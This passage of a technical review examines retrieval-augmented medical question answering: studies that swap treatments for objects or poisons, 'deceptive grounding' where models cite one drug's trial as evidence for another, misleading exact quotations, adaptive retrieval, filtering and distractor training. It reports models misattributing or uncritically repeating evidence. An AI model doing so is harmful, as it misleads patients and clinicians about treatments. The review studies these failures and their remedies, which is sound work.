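*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the evidence is absurd. The researchers started with 203 questions about whether one treatment led to a higher, lower or equal outcome compared with another. Each came with the trials that experts had used to answer it, about two on average. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and its trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as heroin. This produced 809 altered questions.

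Nine models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for the treatments with changed names than for the real ones. When the prompt included the trials, their answers were much the same as before the names were changed. An instruction to be skeptical helped only slightly, raising the average share of "uncertain" answers, compared with the real treatments, by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Larger models and a medical one did no better.

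The responses handled the odd terms in different ways. One questioned the article because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. A third simply calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group. For trials about toxic substances, up to 80% of responses did not flag anything odd.

Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the internal vectors of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the altered trials, the classifier identified "toaster" as an object at its first mention but as a treatment after about six mentions. The shift was smaller when the word was scattered through unrelated trial sentences, so medical context alone doesn't explain it.

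By Bayes' rule, the trials should hardly have mattered. If the chance that a toaster treats an illness is one in a million, a claim from a source that is right 90% of the time raises it to about nine in a million. The text is much more likely to contain an error.

But the test doesn't quite measure unsafe advice. The questions asked what the given studies had found, and a model that correctly reports a finding about heroin isn't recommending heroin. For 46.3% of the questions, the finding was "no difference", which gives little reason to recommend the treatment. For the made-up words, following the evidence would be reasonable, since a doctor who read a trial of an unfamiliar drug called "blirbex" would probably assume that it was new. The failure is clearest for objects and poisons, where a useful answer would report the result and add that the study can't be what it appears to be.

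### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A passage can also be true, current and from a good journal but about another drug. Suppose a doctor asks how well a new drug works, and the search returns a trial of an older one for the same disease. The model writes that the new drug cut relapses by 30% and cites the trial. The trial is real and reports that figure, but for the older drug, so the model's claim is false.

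Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, point out that the usual automated checks miss this failure because they look for claims that don't appear in the retrieved documents, and here every claim does. The researchers tested 13 models under controlled conditions and found failure rates between 8% and 87% in the hardest setting. Models with extra medical training had rates as high as 86.7%, so the training did not protect them.

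Those rates come from prompts designed to provoke the error. Caruzzo and colleagues measured the error in a deployed system and found it in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. For recently approved drugs, the rate was 13.6%. The higher rate makes sense because less has been written about new drugs, so a search is more likely to return papers about older, related ones. The model has also had less chance to learn about new drugs in training.

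When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped attributing one drug's results to another but made unsupported claims instead. A system that removes passages about the wrong drug therefore also needs a model that will indicate when nothing useful is left.

Checking whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question does work. This entity check had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7% against human judgments. At the deployed system's error rate, 78 of 1,000 answers would cite evidence about another drug. If the check's precision and recall hold at that rate, it would catch 77 of them and raise about two false alarms. The check only detects the problem, so someone still has to find the right evidence.

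A related method, *MedRAGChecker* (2026), compares each claim in an answer with known relations between drugs and diseases. This addresses passages that seem to support a treatment but report only a correlation, and claims that match a passage but conflict with a known reason not to give the drug. The method could miss the error in the relapse example, where only the trial is wrong and the new drug may well be a proper treatment for the disease.

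### Accurate quotations that mislead

Even a correct sentence about the right drug can leave a patient with a false belief. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI answers can be highly misleading even when every statement accurately reflects a source. An answer may drop the context a sentence depends on, or leave out something the patient needed to know. The patient may then draw a different conclusion than they would have from reading the original page.

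A page might state that a drug doubles the risk of blood clots and explain in the next paragraph that the risk rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000. If the answer quotes only the first statement, a patient may stop taking a drug they need. The quotation is exact and about the right drug, so neither a citation check nor an entity check would detect the omission.

Such an answer wouldn't count as a harmful flip in most of the experiments in this report, because they score only the answer, not what a reader concludes from it. A doctor may know to ask about the baseline risk, but many users are not doctors. *Position* cites a survey in which almost a third of American adults had used generative AI for health information.

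### Should a model follow its sources?

The best reason for a model to follow retrieved passages is that its training data can't cover everything. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) tested this with a database of medical facts. One question was which disease the new drug pivekimab sunirine treats. The name gives no clue, and a model alone was right in only 1 of 12 attempts, while a database lookup gave the correct answer. For invented drugs, which couldn't have been in any model's training data, the database raised accuracy by about 77 points. For public facts, it changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points in either direction.

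A system that follows its sources is also easy to update. If a hospital replaces an outdated guideline but the model overrides the new one whenever it conflicts with the model's training data, the hospital loses much of the benefit of retrieval.

The case for resistance is that a model which follows every source is only as good as its library. The results from Amirshahi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good the library has to be. On general health questions, a helpful document raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.3 points and a harmful one lowered it by 51.2. If x is the share of harmful documents, retrieval breaks even when:

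9.3 × (1 − x) = 51.2 × x

This gives x ≈ 15%. If more than about that share of the documents is harmful, GPT-4.1 does better without any documents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered fewer questions correctly without documents and so had more room to improve, breaks even at about 44%. On COVID-19 questions, where harmful documents did less damage, GPT-4.1 breaks even at 36%. These figures rest on a few dozen questions and assume one document per prompt, but they suggest that a stronger model needs a collection with a smaller share of harmful documents to benefit from retrieval.

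Mo and colleagues do not say when a model should follow a source and when it should resist it. No single rule would suit every case, because a model that always relied on its own knowledge would fail on pivekimab sunirine, while one that always relied on the text would be misled in the toaster example. Models need to weigh the reliability of the source against their confidence in their own answers, as in the example with A and B. The experiments by Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that they do this badly, since a bare assertion should not outweigh clinical evidence.

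The model can avoid part of the conflict by reporting the evidence separately from its judgment of that evidence. It can state what a trial found, add that the result contradicts standard advice, and explain which of the two it would rely on.

Deceptive grounding isn't really part of this conflict, even though it passes tests of faithfulness. A model that presents one drug's trial as evidence about another has misreported its source rather than followed it too closely. Reading the source more carefully would make the answer both more faithful and safer.

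## What can be fixed before the passages reach the model?

Before passages reach the model, a developer can skip the search, improve the query, score passages differently, filter the results, or change how many passages remain and in what order. In medicine, the most thoroughly tested combination is rewriting the query and filtering the results, which raised a small model's exam scores by up to 12 points. But a step that removes bad passages can also remove good ones, and may then cause more wrong answers than it prevents.

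### Should the system search at all?

Skipping the search prevents harmful flips, but it also prevents helpful ones. Adaptive retrieval tries to search only when it will help. The model first answers closed-book, and the system measures its confidence, for example from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it searches, and the model answers again with the passages.

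Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, proved how much this can gain. A perfect rule for when to search would get a question right whenever either of the two answers is right. With flips counted as shares of all questions:

perfect rule's accuracy = closed-book accuracy + helpful flips = accuracy with passages + harmful flips

The perfect rule therefore beats the better of "always search" and "never search" by the smaller of the two flip counts. In the invented example from the first section, with 60 harmful and 50 helpful flips in 1,000 questions, it would get 750 right, 50 more than never searching. If there were only 5 harmful flips, it would get 5 more right than always searching.

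Dong and colleagues also counted real flips, on about 2,000 questions per test. The search covered 3.5 million Wikipedia passages in some tests and, in others, only a small pool of passages that was supplied with each question and usually contained the answer. The last column shows harmful flips divided by closed-book accuracy.

| Model, questions, source | Closed-book | Five passages | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Harmful flip rate |
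|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 36% |

Some of these flips may come from correct answers worded in ways the answer key didn't list. Still, in the second row, more than a quarter of all answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy hardly moved because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

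Adaptive retrieval also worked best in this case. With a limit of two passages per question on average, it skipped the search for 61% of questions and beat the best fixed policy by 5.1 points, about 30% of the gain possible with perfect decisions. With the pools, where passages rarely did harm, it gained at most 1.1 points when the limit was one passage or more. The larger model's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 under strict exact-match scoring.

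The confidence check takes time, since the model writes a closed-book answer to every question. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that took 107 milliseconds, compared with 201 to retrieve and read five Wikipedia passages. The check therefore saves time only if the system skips more than 107/201, or 53%, of its searches.

#### Confidence on medical questions

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested the idea on 500 questions from each of three medical collections. They used AUROC to measure how well Qwen2.5-32B's confidence separated its right closed-book answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating them.

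| Questions | Closed-book | Five passages | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 23 | 17 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 11 | 13 | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist level | 14.8% | 26.0% | 66 | 13 | 0.51 |

Confidence was informative on questions where searching made little difference, but not on the specialist questions, where searching helped most. The researchers tried five ways of measuring confidence and five ways of correcting it, and none helped on MedXpertQA. They advise developers to search every time unless they have tested the confidence signal on the kind of questions their own system handles.

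That advice is sensible for questions as hard as these, but the failure did less harm than the title suggests. Dong and colleagues' result implies that even a perfect rule could have prevented only the 13 harmful flips on MedXpertQA, a gain of 2.6 points over always searching. The flip counts are approximate, since they don't quite add up to the changes in accuracy. The advice is also untested for stronger models. She and colleagues found similarly weak confidence signals in five much larger models, one of which answered 57.5% of a MedXpertQA sample correctly closed-book, but they didn't report how those models did with passages.

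General-knowledge questions look easier to sort into those that need a search and those that don't. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) found that a Llama-3.1 model gave confident wrong answers that searching would have fixed on only 0.4% to 1.4% of questions in three collections. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model chose not to search during a mathematics problem, its answer was usually right. Timing also matters for models that search while reasoning. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) attributes 31% of failures to passages that arrived while the model was still exploring approaches, and 18% to passages that contradicted sound reasoning. In mental health, *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) combined fixed safety rules with the model's own rating of whether it needed evidence, which helped mainly by limiting the damage from searching every time.

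### Rewriting the question

Long case histories make poor search queries, so Kim and colleagues had the model answer the question first, reasoning step by step, and then searched with that answer instead of the question. If the first answer names a likely disease and its treatment, the search looks for passages about those rather than about every symptom in the case history.

To test this, they retrieved 256 passages per MedQA question with each kind of query. An automatic relevance filter, described below, accepted 32% of the passages from the rewritten queries and 13% of those from the originals. The filter makes many mistakes, so the percentages are rough, but both sets of passages were judged by the same standard.

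Rewriting requires the model to generate one extra answer per question. If that answer names the wrong disease, the system will search for evidence about that disease, and the model may become more confident in its mistake. Kim and colleagues report only net accuracy, which doesn't show how often this happens.

### Steering away from the rival diagnosis

Doctors often reach a diagnosis by ruling out the disease that most resembles it. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to search, in a method called contrastive hypothesis retrieval. A language model reads the question and its answer options and writes two short texts. The target hypothesis, H⁺, describes the likely correct answer, and the mimic hypothesis, H⁻, describes the most plausible wrong one. Each passage d then receives the score:

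S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ × sim(d, H⁻)

Here sim is cosine similarity and λ sets the size of the penalty, normally 1.

One test question describes a 65-year-old man with stiff limbs, slow movements and a tremor at rest, who improves on an antiviral drug. The right answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's disease. H⁺ described Parkinson's disease, and H⁻ described a viral brain infection with similar symptoms. When the system searched with H⁺ alone, the top three passages included two reports of drugs causing Parkinson-like symptoms, and the model chose ribavirin, a different antiviral. With the penalty, the search found passages on amantadine's two uses, and the model answered correctly.

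Invented similarities show how the ranking can change:

| Passage | sim to H⁺ | sim to H⁻ | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug causes Parkinson-like symptoms in a patient with HIV | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Amantadine treats Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

With the full penalty, the useful passage moves to the top. But when the two hypotheses are nearly alike, subtracting one from the other removes the content they share, including the evidence the model needs. This caused about 23% of the method's failures. An adaptive version shrinks the penalty as the hypotheses become more similar. Its simplest form sets λ to 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between the hypotheses. A similarity of 0.9 therefore gives λ = 0.1, the weak penalty in the last column.

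With Llama-3-8B generating the answers, average accuracy on three medical collections was 38.2% with an ordinary search, 55.0% with the fixed penalty and 59.8% with the best adaptive penalty. The method also beat four other ways of expanding a query and needed only one extra model call, with about 300 tokens of output.

These gains are hard to interpret because the study has no closed-book baseline. Its scores are also strangely low. With an ordinary search, Llama-3-8B got 41.8% on yes/no questions, worse than random guessing, which suggests that many answers were unusable. On MedQA it scored 51.5% with the fixed penalty, whereas the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% without passages in Kim and colleagues' tests. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the hypotheses after seeing the answer options. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, which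 influenced the choice of passages, and a developer with access to that model could ask it the question directly.

A physician rated 47 of the hypothesis pairs. The answer was right in 6 of 9 cases with an excellent mimic and 3 of 8 with a poor one, but there were too few cases to show that the mimic's quality mattered.

### When does a filter gain more than it loses?

A filter looks at each retrieved passage and decides whether to pass it on. It repairs answers by removing bad passages and spoils answers by removing good ones:

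net change = r × D − g × N × L

- r is the share of bad passages the filter removes.
- D is the number of answers that removing all bad passages would repair.
- g is the share of good passages it removes.
- N is the number of questions with exactly one good passage.
- L is the share of those questions the model gets wrong as a result of losing that passage.

In a hypothetical system, 600 of 1,000 questions have one good passage among the results. Removing every bad passage would repair 80 answers, but losing the good passage spoils the answer 45% of the time. A filter that removes 70% of bad passages and 20% of good ones would repair 56 answers and spoil 54, a net gain of two. If the model resists bad passages well enough that only 30 answers need repair, the same filter would repair 21 and still spoil 54.

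Suppose each of the 600 questions has two good passages, either one is enough, and the filter's mistakes are independent. The filter then removes both passages only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and spoils about 11 answers instead of 54.

Kim and colleagues measured two real filters against expert labels. For the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 question-passage pairs to reply "Yes" if the passage contained supporting evidence and "No" otherwise. It found 65.7% of the relevant passages, and 59.2% of the passages it kept were relevant. The second, GPT-4o without training, found only 32.4% of the relevant passages, but a larger share of the passages it kept were relevant. Since about 22% of all the passages were relevant, we can calculate how many irrelevant ones each filter removed and put both filters into the invented system.

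| Filter | Bad removed | Good removed | Answers repaired | Spoiled, one good passage | Spoiled, two good passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 70% | 20% | 56 | 54 | 11 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 34% | 70 | 93 | 32 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 96% | 68% | 77 | 183 | 123 |

By this estimate, the trained filter helps only when the search returns more than one good passage, and the untrained one does harm either way. The estimate favors all three because it treats every bad passage as equally damaging. As we saw earlier, irrelevant passages tend to be more distracting after reranking, and a filter could similarly let through the most convincing ones.

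Filters differ widely in how much good evidence they lose. *NeocorRAG* (2026) links facts from different documents into chains and drops documents that contribute nothing to those chains. It removed an average of 1.48 documents per question, 1.44 of them irrelevant. The remaining documents covered 80.6% of the needed evidence, compared with 46.9% after a rival filter, Trace. A filter can also target one kind of error, as the entity check does for passages about the wrong drug. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that small models can hardly filter noise at all, which the next section discusses.

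### The filter and the rewritten query together

Kim and colleagues tested plain retrieval, the trained filter, the rewritten query, and the filter and rewritten query together on the five exam collections. They repeated each test with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 passages. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages the six runs.

| Questions | Closed-book | Plain retrieval, best k | Both steps, best k | Both steps, average |
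|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% | 72.7% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% |

The paper's headline gains, which compare the second and fourth columns, are 9.0 points on MedQA, 12.0 on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. A developer should expect smaller gains, because the researchers picked the best k on the same questions they used for scoring. Averaged over all six values of k, the gains are 5.5, 9.3 and 4.3 points.

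Part of the gain came from plain retrieval, which with 32 passages had already raised the MedMCQA score by 9.2 of the 12.0 points. MedQA is the best evidence for the two new steps, since plain retrieval lowered the score there at every k and the combination raised it at every k. The improvement doesn't depend on one search method, since the two steps also raised the MedQA score from 64.8% to 74.4% with 32 passages from BM25.

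GPT-4o gained less. Its best results beat its closed-book scores by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 points on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on MedQA, MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where its closed-book scores were already high.

Filtering alone sometimes lowered scores. With one passage, GPT-4o's MedMCQA score fell from 78.2% to 74.2%, but with eight passages it rose from 75.2% to 77.2%. This fits the arithmetic when a longer list contains more good passages than the model needs, although differences of a few points on 500 questions could partly be chance. Rewriting makes the filter safer in the same way, by bringing in more relevant passages.

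The filter runs once per passage, so filtering 32 passages takes 32 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, in addition to generating the answer that serves as the query. This is practical for a doctor's question but slow for a busy search service.

### How many passages, and in what order?

Some questions need one passage and others need several, so retrieving a fixed number is bound to be wrong for many of them. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether the answer would take two, three or four facts. The system then kept that number of passages. The classifier was right 87% of the time.

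In a second version, the system retrieved five passages, and a 12-billion-parameter model selected the predicted number of passages from these. A third version also put the most relevant passages last. The table shows exact-match accuracy with the strongest search method on three collections of questions that require combining facts.

| Questions | Always five | Predicted k | Predicted k, model picks | Same, best last |
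|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 17.7% | 16.2% | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| MultihopRAG | 60.1% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 53.1% |

Predicting k, the number of passages to keep, did not help by itself on two of the three collections. Better predictions would not have fixed this, because a system that correctly decides to keep two passages will still discard the one it needs if that passage is ranked fourth. In a MuSiQue test with a weaker search method, keeping exactly the right number of top-ranked passages scored 12.8%, compared with 14.1% for always keeping five. The gain came from having the model read the passages and choose among them. The predicted number still mattered, since accuracy on MuSiQue fell to 17.1% when the model also decided how many to keep.

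The order of the passages had a small effect. In a separate test with five passages, Iratni and colleagues measured 55.7% accuracy with the relevant ones last, 54.5% with them first and 53.9% with them in the middle. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that most models do best with the top-ranked passage next to the question, though the test used an old model, Flan-T5-XL, to write the answers.

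#### Learning which ranks to keep

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, tried a method called distraction-aware retrieval, or LDAR. A small neural network receives the similarity scores of all the passages in a long document, but not their text, and chooses a lower and an upper cutoff. The system keeps every passage between the two. For example, with 200 passages and cutoffs 60% and 95% of the way up the ranking, it would keep those ranked 11th to 81st. Leaving out the top ten can make sense if most of them are convincing distractors.

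Training works by trial and error. The network tries a band, the language model answers, and a correct answer makes the network more likely to choose similar bands for similar scores. When Shim and colleagues let the network pick each passage separately, there were too many combinations to explore, and it ended up keeping nearly every passage.

Four closed and five open models were tested on documents of about 128,000 tokens. In the refusal task, the document never contains the answer, so the correct response is that the answer is missing.

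| Models and text supplied | Find a fact | Reason | Compare | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, reranked top five | 75.2% | 65.8% | 42.6% | 74.1% |
| Closed, whole document | 88.0% | 76.9% | 56.6% | 58.4% |
| Closed, LDAR | 90.5% | 82.7% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Open, reranked top five | 71.6% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 70.9% |
| Open, whole document | 56.2% | 45.1% | 23.8% | 49.5% |
| Open, LDAR | 77.3% | 61.7% | 42.9% | 64.3% |

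LDAR did best on the first three tasks while using about half of the document for the closed models and a quarter for the open ones. On the fact-finding task, the open models took 3.9 seconds per question with LDAR and 15.4 with the whole document.

The refusal column matters most for medicine. By that measure, five reranked passages were safer than LDAR's larger selection, which gave the models more material to mistake for an answer. Shim and colleagues couldn't fix this by rewarding refusals in training, because LDAR's network then learned to supply either no passages or irrelevant ones, which made the model refuse. LDAR also has to be trained separately for each model. Its gains might not carry over to searching a medical library, which is harder than choosing passages from one long document.

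Choosing better passages helps less if the model mishandles good ones. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions it had answered correctly without retrieved passages. The model got 51.2% of them wrong when given ordinary search results, and 41.6% wrong when given passages chosen to contain the answer. Strict exact-match scoring probably inflates both figures, but the small gap between them suggests that most of these errors would remain even with perfect search.

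## Can a model learn to resist bad passages?

Further training can make a model much better at answering correctly when none of the passages help, but the model may then make less use of passages that do. Developers can instead add a check without changing the model, such as comparing its answers with and without passages, but this can block corrections from the passages as well as errors. Two remedies described earlier also act on the answering model: switching off the heads that copy words from the prompt, and using the stricter prompt by Rahat and colleagues.

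### Training on a mix of good and bad passages

The basic method, training a model on both relevant and irrelevant passages, is a few years old. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on questions, some with relevant passages and others with deliberately irrelevant ones. RAFT, also from 2024, puts one relevant passage among several distractors and trains the model to quote the relevant one before answering (described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the lower half of each retrieved list with partly relevant and irrelevant passages and can also shuffle the order.

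Amiraz and colleagues tested whether more distracting passages make better training data. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and built three training sets, each with five passages per question. One set used the top five results of an ordinary search, and another used the top five after reranking. In the third, "hard" set, half of the questions came with one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages the team had found or written. The other half came with the five most distracting passages and no relevant one. In every case, the model learned to give the correct answer, even if no passage contained it.

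The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after each kind of training. The first three columns of results are for new questions from Natural Questions.

| Training set | No relevant passage | Relevant passage | All | PopQA, all | TriviaQA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary search | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 78.7% |
| Reranked | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 79.4% |
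| Hard | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% | 82.0% |

Hard training helped most when no passage was relevant, but it did slightly worse than the other two training sets when one was. This is probably because half of its examples reward the model for ignoring the passages and answering from memory. The model then seems to do this sometimes even when the prompt contains the answer.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails. Compared with the reranked set, hard training gained 12.1 points without a relevant passage and lost 3.4 points with one. If u is the share of prompts with no relevant passage, hard training does better when:

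12.1 × u > 3.4 × (1 − u)

This gives u > 22%. The share in the test was about 37%, so hard training did better. On PopQA, the same calculation gives a threshold of 52%, but only about 42% of the prompts lacked a relevant passage, so the reranked set did slightly better. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, the search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions. That is above the first threshold but below the second, and neither threshold was calculated from medical questions.

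Training on ordinary data can lower a model's accuracy when no relevant passage is provided, as it did for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. In that setting, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 15.2% to 13.3% after training on ordinary search results and to 11.5% after training on reranked ones, apparently because it had learned to rely more on the passages whether or not they helped. Training on hard data raised accuracy to 21.4%.

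These results may overstate how well hard training works. A third of the test prompts used passages collected in the same way as the hard training set. The test prompt also told the models to answer from the passages. An untrained model that replied that the passages didn't contain the answer would have scored zero, so part of the rise from 12.8% to 32.0% may come from guessing more often. Even after hard training, the model gave wrong answers to 68% of the prompts without a relevant passage. A medical assistant should often abstain then, and this training never rewards abstaining.

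Training with distractors may matter even more for models that search repeatedly. In *RAGShaper* (2026), an agent trained with distractors averaged 48.8% exact-match accuracy, compared with 33.8% for a version trained only on clean examples.

### Near copies with the details changed

In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) made distractors by altering the gold passage instead of searching for them. A language model picked out the names, places and dates that mattered, rewrote the question to be more open-ended, and changed those details to produce a second passage that also seemed to answer it. It then rated the result as a distractor from 1 to 5. The team kept those rated 4 or higher, allowing five attempts. In medicine, the two passages might be nearly identical paragraphs, one with the dose for adults and the other with the dose for children.

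These distractors supplied 2,589 of the 10,342 training examples. The rest taught the model to plan. When asked for the current distance to the Moon, for example, it planned to find the documents that give a distance, decide which is most up to date, and take the figure from that one. It then worked through the plan and answered. The team kept only examples with good reasoning and a correct answer.

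They trained Llama-3.1-70B on this data and tested it on 12 collections. The score is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of false ones, so abstentions count as zero. The table shows five of the collections and the overall average. For comparison, they also trained the model on answers alone and with their own version of RAFT.

| Questions | No training | Answers only | RAFT | PrismRAG |
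|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (web pages) | 34.2 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| PubMedQA | 80 | 78 | 78 | 90 |
| CovidQA | 80 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| FinQA (company finances) | 83 | 68 | 75 | 71 |
| HotpotQA | 93 | 63 | 90 | 89 |
| Average of all 12 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

After training, accurate answers on PubMedQA, a medical collection, rose from 85% to 92%, and false ones fell from 5% to 2%. But every collection except CRAG had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. Training can also make results worse. On FinQA, accurate answers fell from 89% to 81%, and false ones rose from 6% to 10%. The financial subject matter alone doesn't explain this decline, since the score on TAT-QA, another financial collection, rose from 77 to 90.

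It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the distractors. On CRAG, the fully trained model gave 62.1% accurate and 22.9% false answers, compared with 59.3% and 23.2% when trained without the distractor examples. Kachuee and colleagues conclude that distractor training specifically reduces false answers, but these numbers show a larger effect on accurate ones. The 2.8-point difference in accurate answers is only about 18 of 643 questions, and the model's words were sampled partly at random. The printed results without the planning examples add up to only 97.9%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

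### Is noise filtering inherently difficult?

In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, Liu, Lin and Liu argue that small models can't reliably recognize irrelevant text and that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to teaching larger models to ignore it. They give the example "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognize that "exhausted" matters, a model must connect it with both Bob and the question about his feelings. An attention head compares only two tokens at a time, so the model needs several layers to connect all three. Retrievers and rerankers tend to be small, so the researchers conclude that some noise will always get through.

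The mathematical support comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), who proved that a single attention layer has to grow with the length of a list to find three matching items in it. For models with many layers, they only conjectured a similar limit. Liu, Lin and Liu also assume that judging relevance is as hard as this artificial task. That may be true of some sentences, but most text contains easier clues, and a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. However, using a large model doesn't solve the problem by itself. The 32-layer filter that Kim and colleagues trained missed a third of the relevant passages.

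#### What ordinary fine-tuning has to achieve

The argument about fine-tuning is more precise. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each score:

new score = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ + xᵢᵀ ΔW xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the two tokens, W holds the head's original weights, and ΔW holds the changes made in training. The researchers say that, ideally, irrelevant tokens would get no attention and relevant tokens would keep their original proportions.

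To come close to this ideal, fine-tuning must adjust the scores of all relevant tokens by almost the same amount. Suppose two relevant tokens receive adjustments δⱼ and δₖ. Softmax then multiplies the ratio of their shares by exp(δⱼ − δₖ). If each share may differ from the ideal by at most a fraction ε, then:

δⱼ − δₖ ≤ ln[ (1 + ε) / (1 − ε) ]

For ε = 5%, the two adjustments can differ by at most 0.10. The published theorem gives a stricter limit of about 0.05, but its proof covers a simplified case and drops a term. The looser limit holds in general and leads to the same conclusion. At the same time, irrelevant tokens need much lower adjustments. For example, lowering a token's score by 5 cuts its weight about 150-fold.

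The theorem describes what fine-tuning would have to do to succeed, but doesn't prove that it can't. If the tokens' vectors contained a clear signal of relevance, training could add nearly the same amount to every relevant score. The researchers also assume that the original proportions are worth keeping, which they support with a general result about models that learn two tasks at once, not a proof about retrieval. They acknowledge that one head could filter while another reasons, but expect that such a large change to a finished model would make it forget other skills.

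#### Bending the adjustment

Their remedy is to pass each adjustment x through a function before adding it to the score:

g(x) = max(ξ × tanh x, x) if x ≥ 0, and min(ξ × tanh x, x) if x < 0

The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at 1, and the developer chooses ξ. With ξ = 5, the adjustments change as follows:

| Original adjustment | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
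| After g | −3.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The gap between −1 and 1 grows from 2 to 7.6, which separates irrelevant tokens from relevant ones. The gap between 2 and 3 shrinks from 1 to less than 0.2, so relevant tokens keep nearly the same proportions. Adjustments above 5 stay as they are, so the model can still learn to favor one relevant token strongly.

The table shows average scores over five question collections. In the first row, each prompt contained the gold passages and three distracting ones. In the other rows, each prompt contained the top five search results.

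| Model and passages | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gold and distracting | 50.2 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search results | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search results | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B, search results | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

The new function helped, but ordinary fine-tuning alone produced 84–91% of the total gain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary fine-tuning is often ineffective. Some of that gain may be unrelated to noise, because the models trained on thousands of questions from the same collections and could learn the kind of answer each collection requires.

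The extra 2 points or so are also close to the variation between runs. Setting ξ to 0 turns the method back into ordinary fine-tuning, yet the two sets of scores differed by up to 1.9 points on a single collection. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, since the new function raised 14 of 15 scores with search results. The researchers also cite Ding and colleagues (2025), who found that some specialized training methods help less with newer models.

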